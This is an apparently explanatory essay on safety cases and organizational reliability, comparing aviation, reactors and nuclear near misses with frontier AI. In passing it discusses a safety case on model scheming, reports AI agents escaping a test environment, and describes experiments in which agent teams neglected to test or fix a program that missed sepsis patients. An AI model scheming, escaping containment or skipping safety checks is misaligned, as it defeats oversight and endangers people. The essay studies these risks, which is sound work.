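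A safety case does not guarantee that anybody looks for defeaters. On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that leaking fuel had most likely reached a very hot air duct. The danger had been in the design for decades, and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had helped to produce a safety case for the fleet only a few years before the fire. The review called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified. The people responsible had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this.

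Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for documents that merely approve a decision already made. They see a similar danger in AI, where most proposed safety cases focus on whether to release a finished model. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that tests are only part of the evidence. AI developers would find this approach harder to follow because, as Lee and colleagues note, developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. A company that builds a product on somebody else's model may not control when that model changes.

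### Confidence in safety cases for frontier AI

Confidence in a safety case depends on confidence in each of its parts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examined a fragment of a case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, with seven components that all had to hold. If doubts about the components are independent, 95 percent confidence in each gives only about 70 percent confidence in the fragment, and 95 percent confidence in the fragment requires about 99.3 percent in each. A complete case has many more components. Separate arguments for the same claim could raise overall confidence if they do not share a weakness.

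Barrett and colleagues found it hard to obtain credible probabilities for the components, although trying to estimate them helped to improve the safety case. They experimented with using language models instead of a panel of experts. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but they can still be wrong, and different models often make the same mistakes.

If a safety case warrants 95 percent confidence, and there would be a 1 percent chance of serious harm if it were wrong, the overall risk is at least 1 in 2,000. That risk may be acceptable if the harm is limited, but not if it is catastrophic.

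In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind claimed that to cause such harm a model would need to hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans could and to understand its own situation, and it used tests to argue that Gemini could do neither. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of the case by six outsiders led by Stephen Barrett, which took about four person-months.

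They judged the tests to be moderate evidence that the model lacked these abilities on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak evidence that it lacked them in real use. They also challenged the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled employees from causing it. In July 2024, however, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, though nobody had hidden anything. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

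The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike failures were both mistakes, so they do not show that a scheming model would succeed, and Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. But the CrowdStrike failure shows that one bad change can get past ordinary controls and do enormous damage. An AI model with permission to make such changes might not need much stealth. The reviewers could not assess overall confidence in the safety case because it left too many known doubts unresolved. They also described it as unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for releasing a model, and said its gaps reflected the state of the field.

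Clearer documents may not solve the problem if the people who sign them don't understand them. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that developers under pressure to release quickly can now have AI produce a coherent safety case that nobody has thought through, whereas writing a good case used to be evidence that the writers understood the system. They propose requiring decision-makers to explain the case, predict how the system would behave in new situations and state what they do not understand. They devised tests of these abilities for a fictional robotics company but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers.

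A developer could also make a claim that is easier to check. Barrett and colleagues (2025) contrast the claim that a system poses no risk with a weaker one, that the probability of harm above a stated number of deaths or dollars is no more than a stated percentage. Adding a period of use would give the weaker claim the form of a risk bound. DeepMind's case did not define severe harm, give a probability or specify how widely Google's roughly 185,000 employees would use the model, so even a reader who accepted its argument could not work out how much risk remained.

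## Deciding whether operating experience can supply the missing evidence

Airliners seem to be an exception to these difficulties. They are complex and tightly coupled, and nobody could have tested them long enough to show in advance that they were safe, yet they rarely crash. In 2025 airlines had 51 accidents, eight of them fatal, on 38.7 million flights, according to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association. They averaged one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights from 2021 to 2025, compared with one per 3.5 million from 2012 to 2016.

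The figures still depend on what counts as an accident. IATA reports 394 deaths on board in 2025, but Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) reports 67. Boeing covers only larger jets and leaves out the year's worst crash, Air India 171, because the crash's cause had not been officially determined. Flying is very safe by either count, and people sometimes argue that engineers who can build safe airliners can also build safe reactors.

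### Why airliners are so reliable

Officially, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a new airliner by testing its parts and combining the results in calculations. John Downer, who studies technology and risk at the University of Bristol, argues that this process cannot explain why airliners are so reliable. To build a system that fails once in 10,000 hours, engineers must anticipate conditions that arise about that rarely. Each tenfold improvement in reliability requires them to anticipate conditions ten times rarer, as he explains in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*. Tests and models miss too much of the real world for engineers to reach one failure in a billion hours this way.

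His own explanation begins with how slowly airliners change. Although electronic flight controls and composite materials both promised to save fuel, manufacturers waited to use them until military aircraft had flown with them for decades. The FAA can therefore look at how earlier models performed, check that the changes will not make a new model worse, and expect it to be about as reliable.

Airliners also fly a great deal. By Boeing's count, 30,660 jets flew 78.3 million hours in 2025, and jets have flown 1.97 billion hours since 1959. If a kind of system had never failed catastrophically in all that time, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its failure rate at about 1.5 per billion hours, close to the usual requirement of one. But this treats every jet since 1959 as the same design. Any single model has flown far fewer hours, so the evidence is this strong only if experience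 with one model applies to the next.

The aviation industry learns from what goes wrong. Early in 1954 a de Havilland Comet broke up over the sea, and investigators could not work out why. A second broke up within four months. Investigators recovered the wreckage and found that stress had concentrated at the corners of the square windows, and airliners have had rounded windows ever since. Such crashes were terrible, but society could bear them and keep flying. Manufacturers also study much smaller problems, such as delays, cancellations and heavy maintenance work, according to the National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994).

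Relying on operating experience is expensive for manufacturers, who have to pay for investigations, accept blame and forgo tempting innovations. Downer doubts that rules alone could make them do so, because no regulator can define exactly what counts as a "light modification" of an old design. Aviation accident investigation is also less reliable than the industry's reputation suggests. IATA found that countries had completed reports in line with international rules for only 63 percent of accidents from 2019 to 2023, and for only 19 percent of those in Africa, the region with the highest accident rate.

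Downer explains the reliability of the aircraft better than the safety of flying as a whole. In *Watching the Watchmaker* (2009), he cites official figures for 120 major accidents with known causes between 1982 and 1991. Failures of the aircraft's design or systems caused only 12.5 percent of them, while human error caused 71.7 percent. His idea of slow change is also imprecise. He treats composites as a modest step because the military used them first, but acknowledges research by Slayton and Spinardi in which many aviation engineers considered them radical. If an innovation can count as modest once it has succeeded, the theory is hard to test. An assessor should therefore decide in advance which changes would make the old record irrelevant.

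### Aloha Airlines flight 243

On 28 April 1988, an 18-foot section of the upper fuselage tore off a Boeing 737 flying at 24,000 feet between two Hawaiian islands with 95 people on board. The wind swept a flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, out of the aircraft to her death. The pilots managed to land on Maui.

Boeing's engineers knew that fuselages crack with age. They had divided the aluminum skin into panels about ten inches square, bordered by metal straps meant to turn a spreading crack aside. The skin would flap open around one panel and let the air out safely. The design allowed for tears of up to 40 inches, based on the damage a broken engine blade might do. Engineers also believed that no crack could grow from invisible to 40 inches between two inspections.

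They had good reasons to believe this. Boeing had driven two 15-inch blades through a pressurized section of fuselage, and the skin flapped open as planned. It had also pressurized and depressurized half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice as many times as the aircraft was designed to endure, without producing a major crack.

But the test fuselage was new, dry and properly glued, while the Aloha aircraft was 19 years old and flew short routes in warm, salty air. Flaws in the glue had let salt water seep between the layers of its skin. The resulting corrosion put stress on the rivets, and tiny cracks formed at a whole row of rivet holes. These cracks suddenly joined into one tear, too long for the straps to stop. *Demonstrating damage tolerance of composite airframes* confirms that the original design did not account for this kind of cracking.

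Downer calls this an epistemic accident, one caused by a well-founded engineering belief that proves false. He considers such accidents unavoidable because engineers must rely on the beliefs they are testing to decide which conditions a test should reproduce. A fully realistic test of the 737 would have taken decades and hundreds of aircraft.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed Aloha's maintenance program for failing to find the damage. The board considered the airline's eight-year inspection cycle too long to catch this kind of corrosion early. Aloha replied that the cracks had been undetectable and that inspectors later found similar ones in other old 737s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Probers Blame Aloha Airline in Fatal Accident*. One board member, Joseph Nall, dissented and said the whole industry shared responsibility for neglecting its aging aircraft.

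The NTSB's findings weaken Downer's claim that nobody could have avoided the accident, since the industry already knew that some early 737s had flaws that led to cracking. They do not weaken his point about the false belief, because better inspections might have saved this aircraft without anyone learning that the straps could fail.

### What each kind of accident can teach

Downer compares epistemic accidents with Perrow's system accidents:

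| | System accident | Epistemic accident |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Small failures combine | A well-supported belief is false |
| Can engineers predict it? | No, there are too many combinations | No, their tests depend on the same belief |
| Where is it most likely? | In complex, tightly coupled systems | In highly innovative systems |
| Will it happen again? | Rarely in the same form | Probably, until engineers correct the belief |
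| What can they learn? | Little that is new about the parts | Something specific about every similar design |

The contrast is too sharp in places. The incident at Davis-Besse began almost exactly like the accident at Three Mile Island 18 months later, so a combination of failures can recur, and operators can learn from it. Downer also writes that nothing like the Aloha accident has happened since, but *Multiple-site Fatigue Cracking of Fuselage Structure Due to Improper Rivet Installation* (Zakar, 2023) describes another airliner whose skin flapped open in flight after cracks formed at many points along a joint. The cabin lost pressure, and the crew made an emergency landing.

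Epistemic accidents are very useful to engineers because they can recur, but this also means that every similar aircraft may have the same flaw. The 737 fleet had some protection because its aircraft had aged differently. The Aloha aircraft was among the oldest and flew in a harsh climate, so it failed before most of the others, and their owners had time to inspect them. A fleet of identical machines used in identical conditions would give much less warning.

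### Concorde

Concorde, the supersonic airliner, entered service in 1976 and had no fatal accident for 24 years. On 25 July 2000, one ran over a strip of titanium on a Paris runway, burst a tire and caught fire, and 113 people died. That single crash moved Concorde from one of the best safety records in aviation to one of the worst. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2001) put its loss rate at 12.05 aircraft per million departures, about seven times the average for all jets since 1959.

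That rate implies about 83,000 departures. By the rule of three, even no losses in that many departures would leave an upper limit of 36 losses per million, 20 times the average for all jets. The one crash is also weak evidence for the conclusion Downer draws from it, that regulators had been wrong about Concorde's safety. An aircraft with the average loss rate would have had about a 14 percent chance of at least one loss in that many departures.

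The records of other airliners could not supply the missing evidence because Concorde was so different. It flew more than twice as fast and needed special alloys, an unusual wing and steep landings. Its engines shared housings, which regulations forbade on other airliners. Concorde's own flights did produce warnings. Tires burst during take-off on four occasions between 1979 and 1981, according to Himal Southasian's *The Concorde and the nuclear reactor*. But only 14 aircraft entered service, so there were few flights to learn from and few aircraft over which to spread the cost of a redesign.

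### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX, by contrast, belonged to a family of aircraft with a very long record. Boeing gave it larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled. To make it fly like older 737s, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down repeatedly because of one faulty sensor. A Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The family's record was good evidence about the unchanged parts but no evidence about MCAS.

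Even the MAX's lifetime record now makes the flaw look minor. Boeing reports 0.27 losses per million departures by the end of 2025, compared with 0.16 for the previous generation of 737s. But most of those departures came after regulators had required a redesign and let the aircraft return to service, so the lifetime average understates how dangerous the aircraft was before the redesign.

The FAA had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing's own employees. Downer's *Watching the Watchmaker*, which appeared nine years before the first crash, explained that the FAA relied on such delegation because its staff could not match the hands-on knowledge of the people who designed aircraft. They therefore assessed the engineers instead of the aircraft. Between 1980 and 1992, the number of these deputized engineers rose 330 percent, while the FAA's own certification staff grew 31 percent. For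 the Boeing 747-400, the FAA delegated an estimated 75 to 95 percent of test plans in the branches that handled advanced computer systems, and much less in the airframe branches. The regulator therefore depended most on the manufacturer where the technology was newest and past experience was least useful.

Downer does not class the MAX crashes as epistemic accidents, because he thinks Boeing could have avoided the design flaws. He takes a similar view of the 737 MAX that lost a fuselage panel in January 2024, apparently because somebody had left out the bolts. He warns against concluding too much from a few cases, but he suspects that Boeing has become less willing to make the costly choices that once made its aircraft reliable. The second MAX crash came less than five months after the first, and the same software contributed to both, which shows that an investigation does not protect passengers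 while the fleet keeps flying.

### A checklist for service records

A service record can support a risk bound only if several conditions hold at the same time. For example, heavy use does not help if the design changes so often that the old record no longer applies.

| Question | Airliners | Reactors | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has there been enough use to support the limit? | Nearly, if the record covers many models | No | Yes for common harms, no for very rare ones |
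| Is the design still the one that built up the record? | Mostly | Often not | Rarely for long |
| Can society bear the accidents it would learn from? | Yes | Not a series of meltdowns | Only for limited harms |
| Will outsiders find the cause and publish it? | Usually | After major accidents | Uncertain, since companies hold most of the records |
| Will the manufacturer correct every copy before the accident recurs? | Usually, but not with the 737 MAX | Slowly, plant by plant | Quickly, but the correction may have side effects |

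To answer the second question, the manufacturer should list every change since the record began and the evidence for each. With such a list for the 737 MAX, a regulator would have found decades of evidence for most of the aircraft and almost none for the MCAS software, and could have concentrated its own staff on MCAS.

### Reactors

Reactors fall far short on the first question. Even if no core had melted in the world's roughly 21,000 reactor-years of operation, the rule of three would support an upper limit no lower than one melt per 7,000 reactor-years. The rate claimed in the recent Japanese assessments is about one per 400,000 reactor-years. Supporting that figure would take 1.2 million reactor-years without a melt, or about 2,700 years of operation by today's fleet.

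Reactor designs also vary far more than airliner designs. They differ in type and generation, and builders adapt each plant to local dangers such as floods and earthquakes. Downer accepts that the nuclear industry learns from its accidents, but he expects its lessons to be fewer and broader than aviation's. For example, nuclear engineers have learned not to put all the backup generators where one flood can reach them, while aviation engineers learn details such as how a particular row of rivets ages in salty air.

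Building many small reactors to one design would make each plant's experience more useful to the others. But a thousand identical reactors would still need 300 years without a core melt to support a limit of one per 100,000 reactor-years, and they would all share any flaw in the design. Operators can learn from leaks, failed pumps and other small events long before then, which surely makes plants safer but does not supply a count of the severe accidents that a regulator wants to limit.

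### The case for learning from ordinary AI failures

Frontier AI companies can learn from ordinary failures faster than the aviation industry can. Suppose the agents in the illustrative service, which complete 100 million tasks a day, wrongly delete a file once in every 100,000 tasks. That makes 1,000 wrongful deletions a day. If a correction halved the rate, the company would see the difference within a day, provided it could detect the deletions. Airlines have about six fatal accidents a year, so it would take several years to see whether a change had halved that number.

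The company could also record every step an agent takes and rerun the task many times to find out what caused a mistake. Crash investigators may have to search an ocean floor for comparable evidence. Once the company has a fix, it can update every copy of the model within hours or go back to an earlier version.

Developers can keep these lessons even if they replace models rapidly. A developer can turn each failure into a test for all later models, much as Boeing collects lessons from service in a manual for designing new aircraft. It can also leave the software around the model unchanged, including the rules on which files an agent may delete and which purchases need a person's approval. The rest of the system would then still have a long operating record when the model was replaced.

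Releasing a new model to 1 percent of users first would restore some of the protection that uneven aging gave the 737 fleet. In this example, the model would complete a million tasks a day and delete about ten files by mistake, while the other users kept the old version. Waymo's robotaxis show that gradual expansion can provide good evidence about an AI system, although driving is a much narrower job.

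This is a convincing case for harms that are frequent, easy to notice and possible to repair. But retraining a model can change its behavior in unrelated tasks, whereas rounding an aircraft's windows has more predictable effects. Users may also never notice a subtle error in a report or a computer program, so complaints could fall because the mistakes had become harder to see. The company therefore needs people to check a random sample of completed tasks.

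### Accidents that AI cannot learn from safely

None of this helps much with an accident that could kill thousands of people. The company could not wait for several such accidents to learn how often they happen, and society might not recover from the first. Identical copies of a model could also fail on the same day if they all met the same unfamiliar condition. A gradual release would reveal the flaw in time only if that condition arose while few people were using the model.

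Smaller incidents can still provide warnings. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI published an account of it and strengthened its safeguards. Like the early reports of burst Concorde tires, this account is useful if developers act on it. But a record of such incidents predicts a catastrophe only if the catastrophe would begin in a similar way, and a more capable model may cause one by a route that no earlier model could have used.

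A developer could make its operating record more useful by changing its models less often, as aircraft manufacturers do with their designs. To support a claim that a harm happens at most once a year on average, a developer needs three years without that harm. At its 2026 pace, OpenAI would release about 14 new models in that time.

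## Judging the organization that runs the technology

A company whose technology has not been used long enough without accidents to support an upper bound on its risk may instead ask a regulator to trust how the company operates, citing well-trained staff and managers who listen to warnings. The best evidence for this argument comes from research on high reliability organizations, which run hazardous operations for long periods with very few serious accidents.

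### Flight operations on aircraft carriers

In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organizations that seemed to do what Perrow thought impossible. The organization theorist Karl Weick soon joined them. They studied flight operations on US Navy carriers, civilian air traffic control, and the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric, which ran a power grid and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that questionnaires and formal interviews were of little use because nobody yet knew what to ask, so the team relied on intensive case studies. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes how they followed two carriers, under four captains, through training and across the Pacific.

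An aircraft carrier looked unlikely to be safe. Jets took off and landed on a short, rolling deck among fuel and live bombs. Many of the crew were about 20, almost the whole crew was replaced every 40 months, and no one on board knew every task a day's flying required.

Rochlin and colleagues found habits that made up for much of this. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the deck had a duty to stop flight operations on seeing a danger, and nobody punished a sailor who turned out to be wrong. Units debated the next day's flight plan, and senior officers decided only when the units could not agree. Because of the constant turnover, nearly everyone was teaching or learning, and newcomers questioned old routines.

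People also constantly checked one another. A landing jet catches a cable, and the crew has to set four engines below deck for the aircraft's weight and speed. If they set them for too heavy an aircraft, the cable can tear out the jet's hook, and if they set them for too light an aircraft, the jet can roll off the deck into the sea. As many as a dozen people listened in on these settings. By April 1987, the carrier *Enterprise* had made 250,000 such landings, or about a million settings, and had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong setting.

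That record supports an upper limit of about 3 losses per million settings, by the rule of three. Rochlin and colleagues put the rate for the whole fleet at about one in a million, based on veterans' estimates of six or seven serious errors in 20 years. An organization can therefore bound the risk of a single step that it repeats hundreds of times a day and whose failure nobody could miss.

The evidence about whole organizations is weaker. Roberts concedes that most of this research covers organizations chosen because they seem reliable, so it cannot show whether organizations that had disasters followed the same practices. The team also studied only parts of each organization. The *Enterprise* ran aground off San Diego, perhaps partly because the Navy had combined two demanding exercises into one. Roberts lists the explosion of a Pacific Gas and Electric gas pipeline at San Bruno, California,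 among recent failures of reliability.

Weick and two colleagues later reduced the findings to five habits. Reliable organizations look for failures they have not yet seen, resist simple explanations, keep a close watch on operations, practice improvising, and let whoever has the expertise decide. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) applied these habits to AI and concluded that nobody should deploy it where the people around it could not work this way. Police using face recognition at 15 public events in South Wales caught 234 wanted people and had 2,451 false alarms. Staff at such an event can check each alarm, but an officer facing an armed suspect cannot.

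### Whether these systems were hard to control

Perrow's theory concerns systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled, and Dulac and colleagues argue that the Berkeley team's examples were neither. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far apart, so controllers have time to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can delay its flights or send aircraft elsewhere. La Porte himself wrote, with Paula Consolini, that such organizations had "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations". Even the young sailor only had the authority to stop a landing, not to order one.

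Dulac and colleagues contrast carriers with the space shuttle, which NASA would never have launched if it had waited for the kind of knowledge a carrier crew has. The shuttle had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, though some had backups. At any time, NASA had over 3,000 waivers that let the shuttle fly with possible problems unresolved. Foam had been falling off the fuel tank during launches for two decades, and engineers still did not fully understand why.

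This objection is convincing for air traffic control, and Rochlin and colleagues noted that controllers stay well away from the limits. It is less convincing for carriers, which they described as too complex for anyone to know in full. But most of that complexity came from coordinating people. The crew understood cables and catapults well, so a listener could recognize a wrong setting at once. People checking a new AI model often don't know what its correct behavior is, and a dozen of them could see the same error without noticing it.

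The carriers also had fewer conflicts between safety and output than most companies do. When the Navy shortened one ship's training by two weeks to save money, the researchers saw the risks to crew and equipment rise.

### Near misses with US nuclear weapons

Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). In a passage that *High reliability organizations* quotes, he described the optimists' view as a plausible belief that well-designed organizations "can compensate for well-known human frailties". Nuclear forces looked like a hard test for Perrow's theory, because the military had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, and no nuclear weapon had ever gone off by accident. Sagan searched declassified records and interviewed people who had served, looking for occasions when one nearly did go off, or when a mistake could have started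 a war.

Around midnight on 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence and raised the sabotage alarm, which set off alarms at other bases. The figure was a bear, according to NTI's *When a Bear Almost Set off WWIII*. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring rang the alarm for nuclear war instead. Pilots boarded aircraft armed with nuclear weapons, and a commander who had realized the mistake drove onto the runway to stop them from taking off. Each aircraft carried only one pilot, who Sagan told the news site Racket was the only safeguard against the weapon's use.

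The other involved no malfunction. Sagan recounts, in a passage quoted by Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010), that an Atlas missile at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California was ready for a test launch when the crisis began. Crews fitted nuclear warheads to other missiles at the base, but the test went ahead on 26 October without new orders from Washington. Soviet observers who knew about the warheads could have mistaken the launch for an attack.

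In a conference abstract, *Limits of safety*, Sagan named three conditions that limit safety in these organizations. Extra safety devices often bring hidden common-cause failures, tight coupling spreads one failure quickly to other systems, and people protect their own interests, which keeps the organization from learning from accidents and near misses. Volk Field illustrates tight coupling, because an alarm at one base put pilots in their aircraft at another before anyone had identified the intruder. Several of the near misses were unknown until Sagan found them, which fits the condition about people protecting their own interests, although ordinary military secrecy would also explain it.

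A defender of the military can reply that in each case something stopped the accident. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* notes that several bomber accidents nearly caused nuclear explosions, but at least some safety systems worked. The United States also stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air the day after one crashed near Thule, Greenland, in 1968, so it did learn, though only after many accidents.

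An assessor should judge how reassuring a near miss is by what stopped the accident. A safety switch inside a bomb is more reassuring than an officer with a vehicle near the runway, because the switch will be there next time and the officer may not be. The absence of accidental explosions is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. By the rule of three, 81 years without one supports an upper limit of about one every 27 years, which would be an unacceptable rate.

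### How *Challenger*'s seals became acceptable

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching *Challenger* the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared the rubber seals in the boosters would fail in the cold. Managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

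NASA had known for years that hot gas was eroding the seals. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined why competent people kept launching shuttles anyway, and found that they had not knowingly gambled with lives. Each time a shuttle came back with damaged seals, engineers and managers took its return as a sign that this much damage was tolerable, and the next flight became easier to approve. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually come to treat a departure from their own safety standard as normal because nothing terrible has happened yet. Pressure to keep to the launch schedule contributed. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the end, people who urged caution had to prove that a launch was unsafe, whereas NASA had once required proof that it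 was safe.

The shuttle had completed 24 flights before this one, but by the rule of three, that many successes cannot rule out a failure rate of about one in eight. The managers' mistake was partly statistical, and they could make it without breaking a rule. An assessor will therefore not find this kind of drift by checking that the paperwork is complete. It is more useful to compare today's standard with the original one and ask what evidence justified each change.

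### Whether anyone could have known

Perrow holds that some accidents come from combinations of failures nobody could have foreseen. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that people knew the hazards before disasters such as *Challenger*, Bhopal and Chernobyl, and that organizations failed to act. They call it a misconception that these were freak accidents of the kind Perrow describes. In one of their examples, risk staff at Silicon Valley Bank ran a test showing that higher interest rates would endanger the bank's bonds. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its model, and it collapsed about two and a half years later.

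If Kroll and colleagues are right, a regulator should protect people who raise concerns and give safety staff the power to stop a project. If Perrow is right, those measures won't prevent some of the worst accidents, so the regulator also has to limit how much harm an accident can do or how widely people use the technology.

Kroll and colleagues chose disasters that investigators had already studied closely, and a long investigation will usually find someone who had worried about the cause beforehand. NASA had more than 3,000 waivers in force for the shuttle, so almost any critical part that failed would have been a hazard it had known about and accepted. Managers could not have used the list of waivers to predict which part would fail next. To show that organizations ignore warnings they should have heeded, researchers would also have to count the equally serious warnings that no disaster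 followed.

*Challenger* is a strong case even by this standard, because the engineers named the part, the condition and the day. Chernobyl is a weaker case, because Kroll and colleagues attribute it to interactions among components that worked as designed. They also cite Perrow for the idea that designers who foresee a failure will usually design it out, so their evidence is compatible with his view. A better organization can prevent many of the disasters that follow a specific warning without doing much about those that don't.

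Even a specific warning helps only if somebody has the authority to act on it. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which an assigned devil's advocate had little effect because the others knew the dissent was not genuine. They recommend that organizations agree in advance which concerns will be decisive, so that critics don't have to win the argument each time.

### Signs of drift at AI companies

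Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are already normalizing deviance. They describe four mechanisms, some with much better evidence than others.

| Mechanism | Evidence they offer | How well it supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to produce | Rivalry among companies and between the United States and China | Shows the pressure, but not that companies now demand proof of danger before delaying a release |
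| False assurance from past success | Companies treat benchmark scores and uneventful releases as proof of safety, yet OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 | Shows that controls failed, but OpenAI called the escape a warning and did not treat it as normal |
| Information that does not reach decision-makers | Safety researchers resigned, saying that products came first | First-hand, but their managers may have heard the concerns and disagreed |
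| Weakening of independent oversight | Companies write, apply and enforce their own safety policies | The easiest to confirm, though AI companies never had much outside oversight to weaken |

Barkett and colleagues admit that "consistency is not proof" and that the same facts would fit companies that are learning under difficult conditions. To distinguish drift from learning, they propose comparing each revision of a company's safety policy with what had just happened. Loosening the rules after a competitor's release suggests drift, while changing them after new safety findings suggests learning. Companies' changes to their commitments to pause development are an obvious place to start. Nobody has done this analysis yet, so for now drift is a reasonable suspicion.

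A regulator could not infer an accident rate even from proof that an organization had drifted. Barkett and colleagues say that their historical cases, which they chose because investigators had documented them thoroughly, do not show how often drift ends in disaster. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found drift in every industry it covered, including oil and gas, nuclear power and aviation. Airlines rarely crash, so an organization can evidently drift in some respects and still be very safe.

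### Experiments on teams of AI agents

Researchers can run a team of AI agents repeatedly under different structures and compare the results, whereas nobody can rerun NASA to see whether a different structure would have saved *Challenger*. Such teams also now do some of the work that assessors would otherwise judge by looking at people. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues) found that agents trained to behave well alone could behave worse together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why and tested remedies.

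In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and every missed case was fatal. The agents were told to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating 27 of them would already cost $1,080 per patient, averaged over all 100. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. In a second task, they built a news recommender, and the most popular articles were mostly misinformation.

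Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers that could not message one another. They tested five of Anthropic's Claude models, usually about 30 times in each arrangement. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the team's program caught 28 sepsis patients at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program, which means it missed about 16 more of them. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Testing the model alone, or testing the team on only one task, would not have predicted how the team did on the other task.

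| Change to the team | Effect on safety |
|---|---|
| A group chat for all nine agents | Helped some models on the sepsis task, but unreliable overall |
| Agents review each other's work, with or without a focus on safety | Unreliable |
| Every programmer is told to take responsibility for the whole system's safety | Did not close the gap on the sepsis task |
| The manager writes a safety document before dividing the work | Helped modestly and inconsistently |
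| One programmer becomes safety lead and may change any file | Helped most models, but unevenly |
| A safety lead and a safety document together | Most reliable, and usually brought the team close to the single agent |

The third result weakens the case for copying a carrier's flight deck, where everyone shares responsibility for safety, and better fits Sagan's account of social shirking. Agents in the sepsis teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, and less likely to fix it when they noticed that it missed patients. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference fell to 4 points after Srinivasan and colleagues allowed for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, so these behaviors statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap. The safety document seems to have worked differently,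 by making each agent more cautious about its own part.

These figures may reflect hindsight, as the findings of a disaster inquiry can, because the AI model that searched the transcripts for such behavior knew how each run had ended. It did, however, have to support each finding with a quotation. On the news task, the three behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All the agents were Claude models, and the researchers chose the two programming tasks because earlier work had already found a gap on them. Having a leader also does not solve every problem, as Paliskara and colleagues' study of group orders showed.

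Still, an assessor can act on this evidence now. A company that uses teams of agents should test the whole team in the arrangement it plans to use and be able to name the agent or person responsible for the safety of the finished product.

### What a good organization is worth in numbers

Even if a team of agents completed 30 runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 10 percent. The carrier crews could set a much lower upper limit because they had repeated one step a million times. An AI company could do the same for a routine step, such as cutting off an agent that tries to leave its permitted systems, if it recorded every attempt and every failure.

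No organization can build such a record for a catastrophe, and nobody has measured how much good practices reduce the chance of one. Suppose an assessor thinks that a technology would cause a catastrophe between once in 100 years and once in 10,000 years under ordinary management. Suppose also that excellent management makes catastrophes 2 to 100 times rarer. The true rate could then be as low as once in a million years, but the upper limit falls only from once in 100 years to once in 200. The organization may have made the technology far safer, but the assessor can count on only the smallest improvement that the evidence supports.

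An organization can also stop deserving that credit. In 2001 the American submarine *Greeneville* struck a Japanese training ship after crew members failed to question their captain, although their job descriptions required it. APSF (2003), the newsletter of an anesthesia safety foundation, said the submarine's culture went from high to low reliability "in a matter of hours". A regulator who relies on a company's organization therefore has to keep checking it, particularly after budget cuts, changes of leadership or a rush to release a product. The regulator can ask how many safety exceptions are open, how old they are, and who can stop a release. It should also ask when somebody last used that power and what happened to them afterward. If nobody ever has, the company has no evidence that the power works in practice.

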